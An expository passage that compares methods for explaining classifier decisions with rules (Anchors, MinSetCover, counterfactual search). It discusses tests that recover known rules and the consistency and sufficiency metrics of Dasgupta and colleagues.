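Nobody knows in advance the ideal rule for explaining a real classifier's decision. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, therefore built 1,000 artificial classifiers, each of them a rule over the features of a Taiwanese credit-card dataset. Each rule had 2, 4, 6 or 8 parts. A part is a one-sided limit, such as "income at most 500", so fixing a feature to an exact value takes two parts. A method passed if it returned exactly the rule that defined the classifier.

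Anchors found a rule without exceptions for 61.7% of the two-part classifiers and 7.8% of the six-part ones, and most of these rules contained redundant parts. The figures for MinSetCover, which looks for the shortest rule with no exceptions among the rows of a dataset, were 44.6% and 1.3%. Its rules had no redundant parts but often left out necessary ones.

Two of Geng and colleagues' methods recovered the exact rule every time. Both use counterfactuals, altered versions of the input that get a different prediction. A rule without exceptions must exclude every counterfactual, so the methods search for one that the current rule allows and add a part that excludes it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a 50-year-old with four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000, and the current rule is "age at most 50, at least four accounts". The search finds two applicants who satisfy this rule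 and would get the loan, one with an income of 900 and one with an income of 600 and less debt. Adding "income at most 500" excludes both. The methods stop when they find no more counterfactuals. A third method, which only sampled inputs, returned rules with exceptions for 11% of the eight-part classifiers.

The test suits these methods better than it suits Anchors. The methods always set their limits at the explained input's own values, so they could match a classifier exactly only if its limits were there too. Anchors also allows exceptions, so it may leave out a condition that almost every input satisfies. Even so, the fall from 61.7% to 7.8% is large enough to suggest that Anchors has trouble when a prediction depends on many conditions at once.

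Geng and colleagues report that Anchors rules for real classifiers usually had three or four redundant parts. If an interval such as "age between 28 and 37" counts as two parts, one is redundant whenever only the other limit matters, so a rule could have several redundant parts even if every feature it mentions is relevant. On the Adult dataset, 87.0% of Anchors rules had exceptions, close to the 80.5% that Ignatiev and colleagues found with a solver for boosted trees.

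The number of redundant conditions could serve as a fourth score. To measure it, an experimenter removes each condition in turn and tests the shorter rule. With the counterfactual search of Geng and colleagues, one test took about 0.09 seconds for the decision tree on the credit-card data and 1.9 seconds for a neural network on another credit dataset. Testing a rule with eight conditions would therefore take between about 0.7 and 15 seconds. If the search misses a counterfactual, the experimenter will wrongly call a necessary condition redundant, and the search did miss some on the harder datasets. For rules that allow exceptions, it would be enough to re-estimate the precision of each shortened rule, though removing one condition at a time can miss conditions that are redundant only as a group.

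Precision and coverage alone don't show how far a method's rule falls short of the best possible rule. A separate test of whether the method recovers a known rule does show this. The test runs quickly, because a classifier with a known rule returns predictions almost instantly. It can't be a score on real data, though, because the experimenter must already know the classifier's rule.

### Consistency and sufficiency

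Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two properties of an explanation method. With e(x) for the rule that the method gives for x, they are

consistency(x) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | e(z) = e(x) ]

sufficiency(x) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies e(x) ]

Sufficiency is precision under another name. Consistency looks only at inputs that get the same rule as x, leaving out any that satisfy the rule but get a different one. Suppose a method gives the rule "A" to (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), and a longer rule to (1,0,0). All three inputs with the rule "A" get the prediction 1, so its consistency is 1. Its sufficiency is only 0.75, because (1,0,0) also satisfies "A" but gets the prediction 0. (Geng and colleagues use "globally consistent" for something else, a rule without any exceptions.)

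An example from Adult shows the same difference. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on the record of a 38-year-old farm worker, once with a precision threshold of 0.5 and once with 0.95:

| Threshold | Rows given this rule | Consistency | Rows that satisfy it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,364 | 1.00 | 7,438 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 53 | 1.00 | 1,690 | 0.98 |

Consistency doesn't distinguish the two rules. The rule from the stricter threshold is three percentage points more precise but has less than a quarter of the other's coverage. One of its conditions is an upper limit on "fnlwgt", a weight that statisticians use to scale the census sample up to the population. A reader learns nothing useful about the man from this condition, but none of the scores measures how useful a condition is to a reader.

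Anchors with a precision threshold above 0.5 have a consistency of 1 as long as the precision guarantee holds, although Dasgupta and colleagues see no immediate relation between consistency and precision for anchors in general. A rule's precision for one class and its precision for another can't add up to more than 1, so the same rule can't pass the threshold for both, and every input that gets the rule has the same prediction. For methods that use a single tree for all inputs, the inputs that get a rule are exactly those that satisfy it, so consistency equals precision. Consistency would therefore add little as a fourth score for either kind of method. It is more useful for methods with no threshold, such as LORE, and for feature weights, where it may be unclear which other inputs an explanation applies to.

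Consistency is also slow to measure, because estimating it requires a complete explanation for each sampled input, whereas estimating precision requires only one model query. The estimator compares inputs that share a rule and counts a rule that appears only once as zero, so it needs enough inputs for the rules to recur. In a test on Adult with a decision tree of 2,048 leaves, whose true consistency was 1, the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. At the 5.43 seconds per explanation that Takemura and Inoue measured for Anchors on a random forest, 4,300 explanations would take about six and a half hours.

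If every input gets its own rule, no amount of computing is enough to estimate consistency and sufficiency reliably. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can then give identical explanations on every finite sample, although one has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. In their experiment with film reviews, a method that highlighted every word had perfect consistency by definition, but its estimated score was 0.
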